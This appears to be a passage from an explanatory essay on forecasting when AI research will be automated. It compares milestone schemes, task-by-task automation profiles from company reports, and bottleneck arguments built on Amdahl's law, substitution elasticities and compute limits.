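Separate steps also make it easier to see what forecasters disagree about, which a single date for automated research would hide. Before AC, Kokotajlo and Lifland differ mostly over how long a task an AC must be able to handle. After AC, their biggest difference is over how quickly AI's taste improves as its capabilities grow, which Kokotajlo put at 3.0 and Lifland at 2.1 on the model's scale in spring 2026. Better data on programmers' productivity would improve the forecast for AC but do little to help estimate how quickly taste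 improves.

### Does coding have to come first?

The sequence puts coding before taste, and a sceptic can object that this order is an assumption. AI might learn to choose experiments better than any person while it still fails at the hardest coding tasks.

The definitions hide this possibility because they don't allow an SC to arrive after a SAR. Coding is part of research, so an AI that does all of a researcher's job can also code. The 2026 definition has the same effect because a SAR must also be an AC. If AI mastered taste before coding, the two milestones would arrive together, when it mastered the last coding tasks. But much of the acceleration from better taste would already have happened by then, so anyone relying on AC as the first warning would get it late.

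AI 2027 took part of this objection seriously, giving a 15% chance that the first SC would already be a SAR or very close to one. One reason was Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard can be easy for machines and vice versa, which makes it difficult to guess which skill will come last. Another was that great engineers and great scientists might plan and correct mistakes in the same way and differ mainly in what they know.

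The case for expecting AI to master coding before the rest of research is that there is far more code to learn from than there are records of good research decisions, and code is easier to grade. AI 2027 gave a 55% chance that a superhuman coder would lack the remaining skills only because its training had not taught them. In that case, developers would build new training tasks, such as predicting an experiment's result. The forecast gave another 30% chance that training an AI researcher would require new methods, perhaps because good research is too hard to grade or because a scientist has to learn from much less data than an engineer.

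Evidence from 2026 makes the order look less secure. According to the AI Futures Project, preliminary results from P-Zero Research put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on a par with human experts in research taste, on tasks with verifiable answers. One of the forecasters took this as a reason to expect AC sooner too, since human-level coding is probably nearer if human-level taste is. That is reasonable if the two skills improve together. But the result could also mean that taste is easier for AI than the forecasters had assumed, which would support the objection. RL works best on tasks with verifiable answers, so the result is weaker evidence about choices that take months to prove right or wrong.

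The forecasters can better reply that AI's taste improves throughout their model. If it is already good when the AC arrives, the second stage is short. With Kokotajlo's settings in December 2025, AI had the taste of a median AI company researcher by the time it made coding about ten times faster. Lifland and Jurkovic had likewise expected the first SC to have at least median taste, although the definition didn't require it. The objection therefore applies more to the names than to the calculations. A forecast that gives only the dates of AC and SAR can leave out an early gain from taste even when the model behind it includes one.

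A simpler model can avoid the question of order. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) doesn't treat coding and research taste as separate skills, and uses 8 parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33. It objects that a single parameter of the larger model, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move AC from 2028 to 2049. The August switch to coding uplift partly addresses this objection. The simpler model has fewer assumptions to get wrong, but because it combines coding and taste, it can't represent a company that has all the coding labour it wants but doesn't know which experiments to run.

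## The case for measuring automation task by task

Coding and research taste may be too broad to treat as single skills. An AI could write reliable code for experiments but fail at writing the software that serves models to millions of users. It could also be good at choosing the next experiment but bad at choosing the next project. The date of a milestone like the automated coder gives little information about which parts of coding AI took over early and which it still can't do.

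Some researchers therefore prefer to describe automation as a profile. They grade every task on a list like Epoch AI's and repeat the grading as AI improves. This gives a separate trend for each of dozens of tasks, some almost fully automated and others hardly at all, instead of a single date on which AI research becomes automated.

Epoch AI argues that without a list of the tasks that make up AI research, forecasters extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure, such as compute or time horizons, and then have to guess what level AI would need to reach to do research. A list lets them see which parts of the job a rising benchmark score covers and which it doesn't.

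### From one job description to sixty tasks

Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, the government database that inspired Epoch AI's list. It describes about 1,000 jobs in the US economy. The job closest to AI researcher is computer and information research scientist, and the first task listed for it is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Almost everything in the hypothetical reward project would count as that one task, so grading that task would provide very little information.

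Epoch AI's six categories follow the research cycle: deciding what to work on, designing experiments and software, building code and datasets, running training and hardware, analysing results, and communicating them. Each category is divided further. The running category, for example, consists of monitoring training runs, keeping large clusters of chips healthy, and keeping the service to users reliable. Epoch AI split a task whenever its parts seemed likely to be automated at very different times, so the list depends partly on Epoch AI's own expectations about automation.

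The table gives an invented example from the reward project for each of the six automation levels.

| Level | AI's part in the task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Two team leaders agree in private which project will give up its chips |
| 1 | Marginal: handy now and then for looking something up or polishing text | A researcher asks AI for related papers, then picks three ideas out of thirty |
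| 2 | Assists: speeds up or improves parts, while a person does most of the steering and reviews everything | A researcher plans the comparison of the two rewards, and AI points out flaws in the plan |
| 3 | Collaborates: does large chunks under close direction | AI analyses the results chart by chart as the researcher asks, and the researcher draws the conclusions |
| 4 | Leads: does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves | AI writes and tests the code for the new reward, and the researcher approves it |
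| 5 | Autonomous: does the whole task with little or no human involvement | AI watches the training run all night and restarts it after a crash, with nobody on call |

These levels describe how a company does its work, not what its AI could do. A company that requires a person to approve every restart stays at level 4 for that task however good its AI becomes, while a careless company could reach level 5 with a worse model.

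Epoch AI graded its tasks by judgement and calls the grades quite subjective. It suggested that companies could classify their own records of AI use in a similar way, and within three months both Anthropic and OpenAI had used its scheme.

### How Anthropic graded its own work

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies disclose three things: how much of their AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. For the first, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth, 378 of them at the finest level of detail, IT之家 reports. Claude then investigated how the company carries out each kind of task and how much AI contributes, and a separate Claude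 model assigned the automation levels.

By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the August work was at level 3 or above.

A jump from 1% to 26% in six months looks sudden, but a steady improvement can produce the same jump when many tasks are just below the cut-off. Suppose the tasks have levels with fractions, such as 3.4, and that these form a bell curve whose width doesn't change. In August about 90% of the curve was above the cut-off for level 3 and 26% was above the cut-off for level 4, which determines how wide the curve is. Raising the share above level 4 from 1% to 26% then requires the whole curve to move up by a little under one level. The typical task would have gone from just below collaboration to about two thirds of the way from collaborating to leading. That is still fast. If it continued, Claude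 would lead half of the work two or three months after August. (All this is rough, because Anthropic gave only "under 1%" and "over 90%" for two of the three shares.)

The method has two weaknesses. A Claude model that grades Claude's work may share its blind spots, for example by counting a task as finished when an experienced engineer would see that the hard part remains. The sample is also drawn from written records, which agents leave for nearly everything they do, but a researcher who drops a project after thinking about it over lunch may leave none. The sample therefore probably contains too few of the tasks in which AI does the least, which would make Claude's share look too large. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor these measures with access to its internal data, which should help with both problems.

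It is also hard to tell level 4 from level 5, since the difference is human supervision. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August. An automatic system blocked about one in 47,000 of them. Another flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people reviewed about 50 of those. These systems look for dangerous actions, and researchers separately approve the results of their own projects. But at this volume nobody can read most of what the agents do, and a record of approval doesn't show how carefully someone checked the result.

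### Some coding is much harder for AI than other coding

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) uses Epoch AI's categories to show what the company's researchers ask agents to do. It measures the agents' output in each category in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. In January most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

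High-level planning still made up a minimal share of the tokens. That share probably understates its importance, since a one-page plan can occupy fifty people for a month. Token counts also measure only where the agents work, not whether they succeed.

OpenAI had an AI classifier judge how the tasks turned out, and grouped them by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. A success rate therefore doesn't correspond to an automation level, because an agent can complete a task without leading the work if a researcher puts it back on track.

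OpenAI's November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), covers how uneven the agents' performance remains. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex inference coding, the work on software that runs finished models.

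Supporters of profiles consider the 46% the least informative of these numbers, because an average can fall while AI improves at every task. Suppose researchers give agents equal numbers of run checks and inference coding tasks, and the agents succeed at 79% of the checks and 25% of the coding tasks, for an average of 52%. The agents then improve to 85% and 35%, so the researchers start assigning four coding tasks for every check, and the average drops to 45%.

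The 79% success rate is useful because Chan and colleagues had found little data on how well AI monitors training runs. It is still far below what level 5 would require. If a run needs ten checks and errors are independent, an agent with this success rate gets all ten right less than 10% of the time.

A much smaller developer found a similar pattern. The ZGCM Team's *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes how researchers at two institutes in Zhongguancun trained a language model of seven billion parameters from scratch. Each researcher directed groups of agents, which processed data, ran experiments, evaluated the results and deployed the model. Nine core contributors then rated the agents as more autonomous in experimentation, monitoring and deployment than in designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms, which depended more on human judgement. Nine people's ratings of their own way of working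 are weak evidence by themselves. But people are unlikely to make the same mistakes as a Claude model grading Claude, and the high rating for monitoring agrees with OpenAI's result.

### Research taste is more than one task

AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and they expected near-term automation to focus on coding. That broad order has held up for two years. Tests of AI's taste since then have given very different results depending on how large a choice the AI has to make.

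The smallest choice is what to do next in a research session that has already begun, when the goal is fixed and there are results to look at. According to the news site gentic.news, Anthropic's best model made a better choice than the human researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) tests the choice of a whole project by measuring how well AI agents anticipate the papers that human researchers go on to publish. An agent's proposal may match none of them and still be good, because people don't pursue every good idea. Experts therefore compared the agents' unmatched proposals with human papers that also had no match, without knowing which were which. They judged the AI proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed, so the mismatch between the agents' proposals and the published papers can't be entirely a difference in preferences. The comparison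 favors the human papers, though, because they describe projects that somebody managed to finish, while many of the human ideas that failed never became papers.

Most questions of research taste have no known right answer. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) gave models a research goal and the results so far, and had them choose what to pursue next. It compared each choice with the direction the original researchers had proposed, without treating that direction as the right answer. A model could agree with the researchers, consistently prefer something else, or keep changing its choice. Different models shared some preferences that the researchers didn't have. If models inside AI companies also share preferences like these, letting AI choose projects could lead several companies to neglect the same ideas.

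The unstable choices are also a problem for tests with an answer key. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) gave 14 models 502 two-choice questions about research and engineering taste. Many models change their answer when the two options swap places, so the test presents every question in both orders and gives credit only if the model is right both times. A model that always picks the first option would score 50% if the two orders counted separately, but it scores zero under this rule. Random guessing scores 25%. A reported taste score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scoring rule.

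These results complicate the milestone schemes' assumption that AI will master coding before taste. More often than not, AI already chooses a better next step in a session than researchers do, yet it fails at three quarters of complex inference coding tasks. This suggests that parts of taste may be automated before parts of coding. It doesn't prove that AI is better at taste than at coding, because one percentage compares AI with people and the other counts finished tasks. Showing this kind of overlap requires a profile rather than two milestones.

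### Why ease of checking predicts so much

The tasks AI does well are usually ones where the work is easy to check. It is easy to see whether a training run has recovered from a crash, but it may not be clear for a year whether a team chose the right project. Trehan and Chopra point out that in open-ended research, somebody has to choose a direction before there is any verifiable objective to check the choice against.

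Training is part of the explanation, since RL needs a grader. Progress can be fast when a task comes with its own answers, as in the benchmark CORE-Bench, where a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the paper's results. According to Anthropic, AI systems went from succeeding about 20% of the time in 2024 to saturating the benchmark fifteen months later.

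Checking also helps after training, because an agent that can recognise a failure can try again. Suppose an agent solves a problem in 30% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. With a quick and reliable test, it can make ten attempts and keep one that passes, which gives it a 97% chance of success (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If it can't tell which attempts succeeded, it has to pick one at random, and its chance stays at 30%.

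Finally, checking affects whether people hand over a task at all. A researcher who delegates always spends time reviewing the result, and has to do the task personally if the AI has failed. Delegating therefore saves time only if

review time < AI's chance of success × time to do the task oneself

If a task would take a researcher three hours and reviewing the AI's result takes five minutes, delegating it saves time on average even when the AI succeeds only 3% of the time. If the review takes two hours, the AI has to succeed more than two thirds of the time. At the 46% success rate that Udinmwen reports, the review has to take less than about 83 minutes. This calculation leaves out errors that the reviewer misses, which make hard-to-check tasks even less attractive to delegate. The same model could therefore lead one task but only assist with another that is equally difficult and takes longer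 to review.

A research project usually includes both work that is easy to check and work that is hard to check. The ZGCM Team, for example, had to choose a design for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each word to earlier ones. It trained six versions on the same amount of data and measured how well each predicted text and how fast it ran. It adopted the fastest version, whose prediction loss was within 0.01 of the best. An agent can run this comparison and report the results, but somebody first has to decide which six designs to test.

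Precise measurements don't always settle a question either. The same team presented general text to the model in order of increasing complexity, which improved its predictions of code and mathematics but slightly worsened its predictions of general text. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the model is for. The team accepted the loss because it wanted a model for mathematics and for searching with tools.

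Ease of checking doesn't fully explain which tasks AI can do. Inference code ought to suit AI, since a program can measure its speed and check its output, yet agents fail at most of the complex tasks. These tasks may be too hard for current models. Simple tests may also miss the failures that matter, such as those that appear only when many users connect at once.

Whether a task can be checked also affects whether it is included in the profile. OpenAI's September success rates include only tasks whose outcomes the classifier could determine. If AI does worse on tasks that are hard to check, leaving them out makes it look better at research than it is. The gap between its apparent and actual ability is probably largest in deciding what to work on.

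### Research that AI already leads from start to finish

A company-wide average can hide the most important change. Two companies, each with 20 projects of ten tasks, could both report that AI leads 25% of the work. At the first, AI leads two or three tasks in each project, so every project still has to wait for people repeatedly. At the second, AI leads all ten tasks in five projects and none in the other fifteen.

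At the second company, by contrast, five projects can continue day and night with people only supervising. If one of them is about making training more efficient, AI is already leading research that improves AI, even though people still lead three quarters of the company's work.

Real companies may well resemble the second one. When a project's goal is a single number that a program can measure, such as the speed of a piece of software, the ideas, code and results are all easier to check, so AI is likely to take over many of the tasks at about the same time. The Anthropic agents that beat two human researchers on a safety problem came close to doing this, although their result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

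Someone who favours profiles can answer that this is a fault in the averaging that can be corrected with the data. Anthropic could presumably group its 15,000 sampled tasks by project as well as by type, and report how many projects AI leads throughout. That number might be more useful than the 26%, but it would be harder to interpret, because a company can divide its work into projects in many ways, and a small project that AI leads throughout may matter very little.

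### Planning without a date

Planners have a different complaint, that sixty trends don't show companies and governments when to act. Anyone who promises to tighten security "before AI research is automated" needs some event that shows when to do it.

A planner could turn the profile into a trigger for action by adding a rule, but equally defensible rules can give very different results. By August 2026, Anthropic had already passed a threshold of 90% of its work at level 3 or above, was about halfway to having 50% at level 4, and had nothing at level 5.

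Epoch AI itself raises a problem with defining full automation as every task reaching level 5, which is that AI systems may not need to do everything that human researchers do. For instance, they might have no use for memos that summarise results if they can share information in another way. They may also need to do things that aren't on the list, or make progress by methods that don't resemble human research at all. A threshold that requires every human task to be automated could then be reached too late or never. Epoch AI adds that an intelligence explosion could, on some definitions, begin well before full automation.

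Rules also change how companies grade themselves. Toner and colleagues note that almost all evidence about the automation of AI R&D comes from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. If reaching level 5 brought new legal duties, a company could keep a person approving everything the AI does and report level 4 indefinitely. Outside evaluators would have to check what the approvers do as well as whether they exist.

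Planners don't need a single trigger for many precautions. A company whose AI leads the monitoring of training runs needs an independent alarm for those runs now, regardless of who chooses its experiments. If AI began to lead decisions about compute, the company would need a different safeguard, such as senior staff approval for large allocations. A task-by-task profile is better than a date for automated research at showing when each safeguard is due.

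Measuring automation task by task is less useful for precautions that depend on how fast AI is improving overall, such as a limit on the pace of development. Two companies could have AI leading the same share of tasks but still progress at very different speeds, depending on how much the tasks still done by people slow down the rest.

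## The case that the slowest remaining tasks set the pace

As AI speeds up the rest of a job, any task it can't speed up takes a larger share of the total time. This has already happened at Anthropic, where engineers now produce code faster than people can review it, making human review a new bottleneck. Supporters of the bottleneck view expect the same thing to happen throughout AI research. They argue that as long as some necessary tasks depend on people, those tasks will hold progress to a moderate pace, however fast the rest becomes.

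### Amdahl's law

The argument rests on Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science for the speedup of a whole process when only part of it gets faster. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 50 of them spent coding, and AI makes the coding eight times as fast. The coding now takes a little over 6 days and the rest still takes 50, so the project takes about 56 days, which is 1.8 times as fast as before.

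More generally, let s be the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and k the number of times faster that share becomes. If the old project took one unit of time, the new one takes 1 − s for the part that hasn't changed and s/k for the part that has. The speedup is the old time divided by the new:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

As k grows, s/k shrinks towards zero, so the speedup can never exceed 1/(1 − s). With instant coding, the project above would still take 50 days, half as long as before. If AI did 90% of the work instantly, the maximum speedup would be 10 times, and at 95% it would be 20 times. The imaginary company whose engineers spent all their time on the hardest 5% of coding, and finished 20 times as many projects, had reached the maximum for 95%.

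Most of the speedup therefore arrives with the last tasks. If AI took over another tenth of the original work each year and did it instantly, research would be twice as fast after five years and ten times as fast after nine. In the tenth year, no human work would remain to limit the speed. Extrapolating from the first five years would badly underestimate the last one. This is the strongest support for the two-date race, which depends on AI having little effect on progress until it can do nearly everything.

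The share s is a share of working time, which can differ a lot from the share of tasks on a list. If one task out of sixty takes a tenth of working time, automating the other 59 would make research at most ten times as fast.

### How strict is the limit?

Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of work stays the same when one part gets faster. That is true of a computer program, but a research team can change its mix. When code takes little effort to write, the team can build and test six versions of an idea instead of spending a week arguing about which one to build.

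Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. Kwa compares the extremes to shoes and spreads. Extra left shoes are useless without right ones, so their σ is 0, while butter and margarine replace each other easily and have a high σ. A more general formula includes σ:

speedup = (s × k^(σ − 1) + 1 − s)^(1/(σ − 1))

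When σ is 0, the formula is Amdahl's law. When σ is 1, it takes a different form, the Cobb-Douglas function, and the speedup is k^s. The table shows the speedup when AI does its share of the work 100 times faster and the team adjusts its mix of work to take full advantage.

| Share of original work that AI speeds up | σ = 0 (Amdahl's law) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 3.3 | 10 |
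| 90% | 9 | 28 | 63 |
| 95% | 17 | 48 | 79 |
| 99% | 50 | 84 | 95 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Under Amdahl's law, automating the last 1% of the work doubles the speed of research. When σ is 1, it adds only about 5%, and research is already ten times as fast when AI does half the work. Tasks that only people can do therefore create a late, sharp threshold only if abundant AI work on other tasks is a poor substitute for them.

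The speedup still has a ceiling whenever σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1. When σ is 0.5, that ceiling is the square of the one given by Amdahl's law, so a team that could do half of its work instantly could become up to four times as fast, rather than twice as fast.

### What eight times as much code implies

Data from Anthropic allow a rough estimate of σ for coding and the rest of a researcher's job. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity. Kwa examined what the figure would imply if it were accurate, assuming that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that researchers divide their time to produce the most research.

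On those assumptions, coding and other work can't be needed in fixed proportion, like left and right shoes. Even if coding were instant, researchers could at most double their other work, by spending all their time on it. They would then need only twice as much code, so they would have no reason to produce eight times as much.

For other values of σ, Kwa calculated how much faster coding must have become to explain the eightfold rise.

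| σ | Code per hour, compared with before | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

Kwa rejects the top row because Anthropic's researchers surely spend more than 3.5% of their time coding, and concludes that σ is probably at least 0.5.

The labour uplift is almost the same in every row. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time on it, so coding must have become extremely fast for them to produce eight times as much code, freeing many hours for other work. If it is a good substitute, they spend more time coding, which explains part of the increase. These effects cancel almost exactly when code output rises about 7.4-fold, so the estimate would vary more between rows if the rise were much larger or smaller.

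AI probably speeds up routine coding more than high-stakes coding. Adjusting for this lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7, and Kwa's central estimate is 2.5. These figures cover only help with coding, so including help with other tasks would raise them.

Others at METR disagree with Kwa's analysis. Its obvious weakness is that a line of code in 2026 may accomplish less than one in 2024. Ten of the open-source developers in METR's early-2025 trial completed tasks both with and without AI, and their changes contained between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines with it. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, which is the middle of that range, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2. If half of the remaining code added nothing to the research, the simple square-root calculation would give an uplift of about 1.5.

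Useless code would also make the estimate of σ unreliable. If a tool made coding very easy and fun, researchers facing a strict bottleneck might well write eight times as much code without getting much more research done. The eightfold increase could therefore reflect either a weak bottleneck, if researchers use their time well, or a strong one, if they waste some of it. Information on how Anthropic's staff now divide their time, and on which code their projects end up using, would help distinguish these cases.

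### Computing power as a second limit

Even if AI removed every human bottleneck, experiments would still need chips. The formula from Redwood Research for combining the two inputs has the general form

research speed = labour^a × compute^(1 − a)

If compute is unchanged and a is 0.5, a value chosen for easy arithmetic, a labour uplift of 3 makes research √3, or about 1.7, times as fast. The progress multiplier is also about 1.7 for algorithmic progress alone, but about 1.5 when bigger training runs are included. Making research twice as fast takes a labour uplift of 4, and making it ten times as fast takes an uplift of 100.

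Kwa converted a labour uplift of 2.83 into a research speedup of 1.77, using the original exponents of Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood post. The resulting speedup is compatible with Anthropic's April 2026 statement that AI's contribution was "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress. With these exponents, doubling the pace would take a labour uplift of about 3.5.

This formula has a σ of 1, so it puts no ceiling on the pace of progress. It implies that a company with a single chip could progress arbitrarily fast if it had enough AI researchers. That can't be right, so labour must become a worse substitute for compute at some point, and the disagreement is about how soon that happens.

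*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates in its main model that labour and compute are strong substitutes, which would let AI researchers speed up progress without many more chips. But an alternative model, which accounts for the growing compute needed for experiments at the scale of the leading models, puts σ (the elasticity of substitution) at about 0. If a company gets ten times as many chips while its leading model also takes ten times as much compute to train, it can run ten times as many experiments of the old size, but no more full-size ones than before. If important discoveries need full-size experiments, extra researchers will soon lack the compute to run them.

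The data behind both estimates are thin, especially on how much compute companies use for research and what they pay their staff. The paper supports the claim that the answer depends on the need for large experiments more strongly than it supports either value of σ.

AI researchers also use compute. A chip can't run an AI researcher and an experiment at the same time, so a company with a fixed supply of chips has to divide them between the two. AI labour therefore costs more than a comparison with salaries suggests.

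Progress can continue when compute is the limit, because companies keep buying more chips. Kwa assumes that compute triples every year, which with an exponent of 0.45 increases research input about 1.6-fold a year without any help from AI. The bottleneck argument is about how much AI adds to this. If compute grew eightfold in two years while labour uplift reached 3.5, total research input would be about five times as high, but AI would have contributed only a doubling. Much of the extra input would offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

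### What economists have learned from other fields

Economists have studied the same problem across science. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a lab that spends a fixed budget on tasks done by people and tasks done by machines. How much AI speeds up the lab's research depends on the share of tasks AI can do, how good it is at them, and how strongly the tasks hold each other back. Most of the paper's examples assume a bottleneck strength equivalent to a σ of 0.5.

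In the United States, about a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If all of those things became infinitely productive, research would be only 2.25 times as fast. (Amdahl's law would give 1.5, but Jones assumes the lab can change its mix of tasks.) If AI could do only half of the machine tasks, with microscopes, buildings and other equipment still needed for the rest, research would be only 1.44 times as fast.

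The results are very different when AI also takes over work from people. In the same model, infinitely productive machines that take over a quarter of the human tasks make research at most 4 times as fast, while machines that take over 90% of them can make it 225 times as fast. A tenfold speedup requires taking over slightly more than half of the human tasks. Just above that point, taking over a few more tasks greatly reduces how productive the machines must be. At 60% of the human tasks, they must become about 100 times as productive to give a tenfold speedup, but at 80% they need to become only about 10 times as productive.

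This suggests that AI companies may advance research more by making a mediocre experiment designer good enough to use than by improving an already excellent coding agent.

One of Jones's two kinds of evidence that the bottlenecks are real comes from earlier work with Ahmadpoor on hundreds of scientific and technical fields. Tasks held each other back in every field, typically with a σ close to 0.5. That study compared teams of people, though, so applying it to machines assumes that machines combine in the same way people do.

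The other evidence is historical. Computers can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take Jones a lifetime by hand, but progress in economics hasn't sped up nearly as much. Computers also transformed important parts of particle physics research, but people kept doing a large share of the important tasks, partly because new tools created new work for them.

Toner and colleagues call a similar possibility the "expanding pie" model. In this model, as AI takes over existing tasks, researchers keep discovering that further progress needs something else that AI can't do. AI research might then become very fast, but full R&D automation would keep moving further away.

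The historical examples are good evidence about narrow tools but weaker evidence about AI that keeps learning new tasks, since a better microscope still can't choose the next experiment. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accounts for this learning by assuming that each 1% improvement in AI technology reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ%. If μ is 1 and people must still do 20% of the work, doubling the technology level lowers their share to 10%, and doubling it again lowers it to 5%. Under Amdahl's law, the highest possible speedup then rises from 5 to 10 to 20. If μ is 0, the limit stays at 5 however good the technology becomes.

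The dispute is therefore partly about how long bottlenecks last. A six-month bottleneck barely affects a ten-year forecast, but one that lasts the whole decade could determine it. The model deliberately leaves out limits on compute for experiments, so it doesn't capture the possibility that chip supply becomes the next bottleneck as the human share of the work shrinks.

Jones also expects AI's effect to vary widely between fields. Superintelligence could greatly speed up pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but might speed up particle physics only modestly. AI research is somewhere in between, because its experiments run entirely on computers but the largest are slow and expensive.

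### The dispute over AI 2027

The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies the bottleneck argument to AI 2027, the best-known milestone forecast. The forecast's progress multipliers rose from 5 for the superhuman coder to 250 for the superintelligent AI researcher and 2,000 for artificial superintelligence. According to the essay, these multipliers compress well over a century of human research into a few years.

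A multiplier of 2,000 is possible only if almost no tasks remain slow. Under Amdahl's law, if AI couldn't help with a task that made up just 0.1% of the original work, that task would limit the overall speedup to 1,000. The essay argues that AI research includes activities as varied as cleaning data, designing tests, managing training runs and checking safety, and that some will surely be harder to automate than others.

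AI 2027 had already addressed this objection with a hypothetical AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but cannot help carry them out. If carrying them out takes half of researchers' time, faster choices could at most double the speed of research. But better choices make every experiment more valuable, so the rate of progress could still more than double. According to the essay, this can happen but probably would not compensate for every slow task. The essay adds that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill, which AI will probably acquire later than the ability to carry them out.

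In the discussion that followed, Greenblatt objected that the essay had misread the milestones. Each multiplier applies only once AI has reached the milestone, which requires it to be good enough at every essential skill, including its weakest. A superhuman coder, for example, must outperform the company's research engineers at engineering as a whole, so an AI that still needs people for one essential coding task doesn't qualify. An AI that is no better than a person at the hardest task but works 30 times faster also speeds that task up.

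AI 2027 agreed, but added that an AI could be worse than people at a few activities if it still did the whole job fast enough. The essayist then accepted that the objection had rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones.

The reply is sound, but it shifts the disagreement from the size of the speedup to when each milestone arrives. If a milestone requires AI to master even its weakest skill, a task that is hard to automate delays the milestone rather than reducing the speedup at that point. The essay's author made this point too, arguing that if the definitions are so broad, AI 2027 allowed too little time between milestones. The reply also doesn't address the years before each milestone, when AI still lacks some skills and people remain a bottleneck.

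A company can have an automated coder (AC), as the AI Futures Model defines it, even if its AI is hopeless at the hardest 5% of coding. That definition doesn't rule out bottlenecks, so the model has to calculate how much they slow research.

Greenblatt argued that once AI can do every task at least as well as people, any remaining objection to very high multipliers has to be about compute, which the essay hardly mentions. Greenblatt guessed that far better taste and flawless execution could make a fixed amount of compute more than 100 times as useful. This guess assumes that the best AI company employees get perhaps ten times as much out of compute as typical ones, and that a superintelligent researcher would be above the best by twice that gap, or two factors of ten. It extrapolates well beyond the range of human ability, where there is no data. Greenblatt saw no sign of a slowdown within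 the human range, but still considered AI 2027's multipliers too high.

### Ways around a bottleneck

A lab can respond to a bottleneck by moving people to it. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never develops good research taste, staff could spend most of their time setting direction, which is a single-digit percentage of the work, and each would steer far more research than before. If the share were 5%, Amdahl's law would allow a speedup of up to 20 times.

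Amdahl's law already assumes, however, that people whose tasks are automated move to the remaining work, so moving them can't speed up research more than the law allows. The speedup will be smaller if some of them can't do that work equally well. Suppose a company has 50 people who write code and 50 who do everything else, and coding becomes instant. If all the coders can do the other work, research becomes twice as fast. If only half can, 75 people do the work that 50 did before, and research is 1.5 times as fast. If none can, research doesn't speed up at all.

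Setting direction may be especially hard to divide among many people, since twenty people won't choose an experiment twenty times better than one person would. Anthropic reports that its staff now generate far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue.

AI may also take over part of the bottleneck. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they go in. A test on past changes found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That saves people some work, but they still have to look for the other two thirds.

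Cheap labour can also replace some experiments. If half of a team's training runs produce nothing useful because of bugs or poor design, and AI checks reduce that to a tenth of all runs, the same chips produce 1.8 times as many useful results. AI researchers could also stop hopeless runs early, analyse each result more thoroughly, or write code that needs fewer chips. Once nearly every run is useful, avoiding wasted runs can add little more. Further gains must come from choosing more informative experiments or using less compute for each one, and nobody knows how far either can go.

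The most radical response is to reorganise research around what AI does well. One reader of the essay pointed out that people built aeroplanes far heavier than any bird by using faster methods than evolution, which takes millions of years. AI researchers might similarly avoid slow experiments and look for discoveries they can make with very small models.

There is evidence that AI is extremely good at some kinds of research where a program can measure every improvement. Anthropic regularly gives its models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make the code run faster without failing any checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating these results as a speedup of real training,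 which starts from much better code. A company could still put more of its effort into problems like this.

Anthropic also argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. If so, a company could automate much of its progress without automating its most original work.

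The danger of this strategy is that AI could become excellent at making the improvements it can measure while everything else lags behind. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one way an acceleration could hit a bottleneck. The essay's author gave a similar answer to the reader with the aeroplanes, saying that building a leading model involves much more than finding better algorithms, and that discoveries made with small models may improve some of its abilities but not others.

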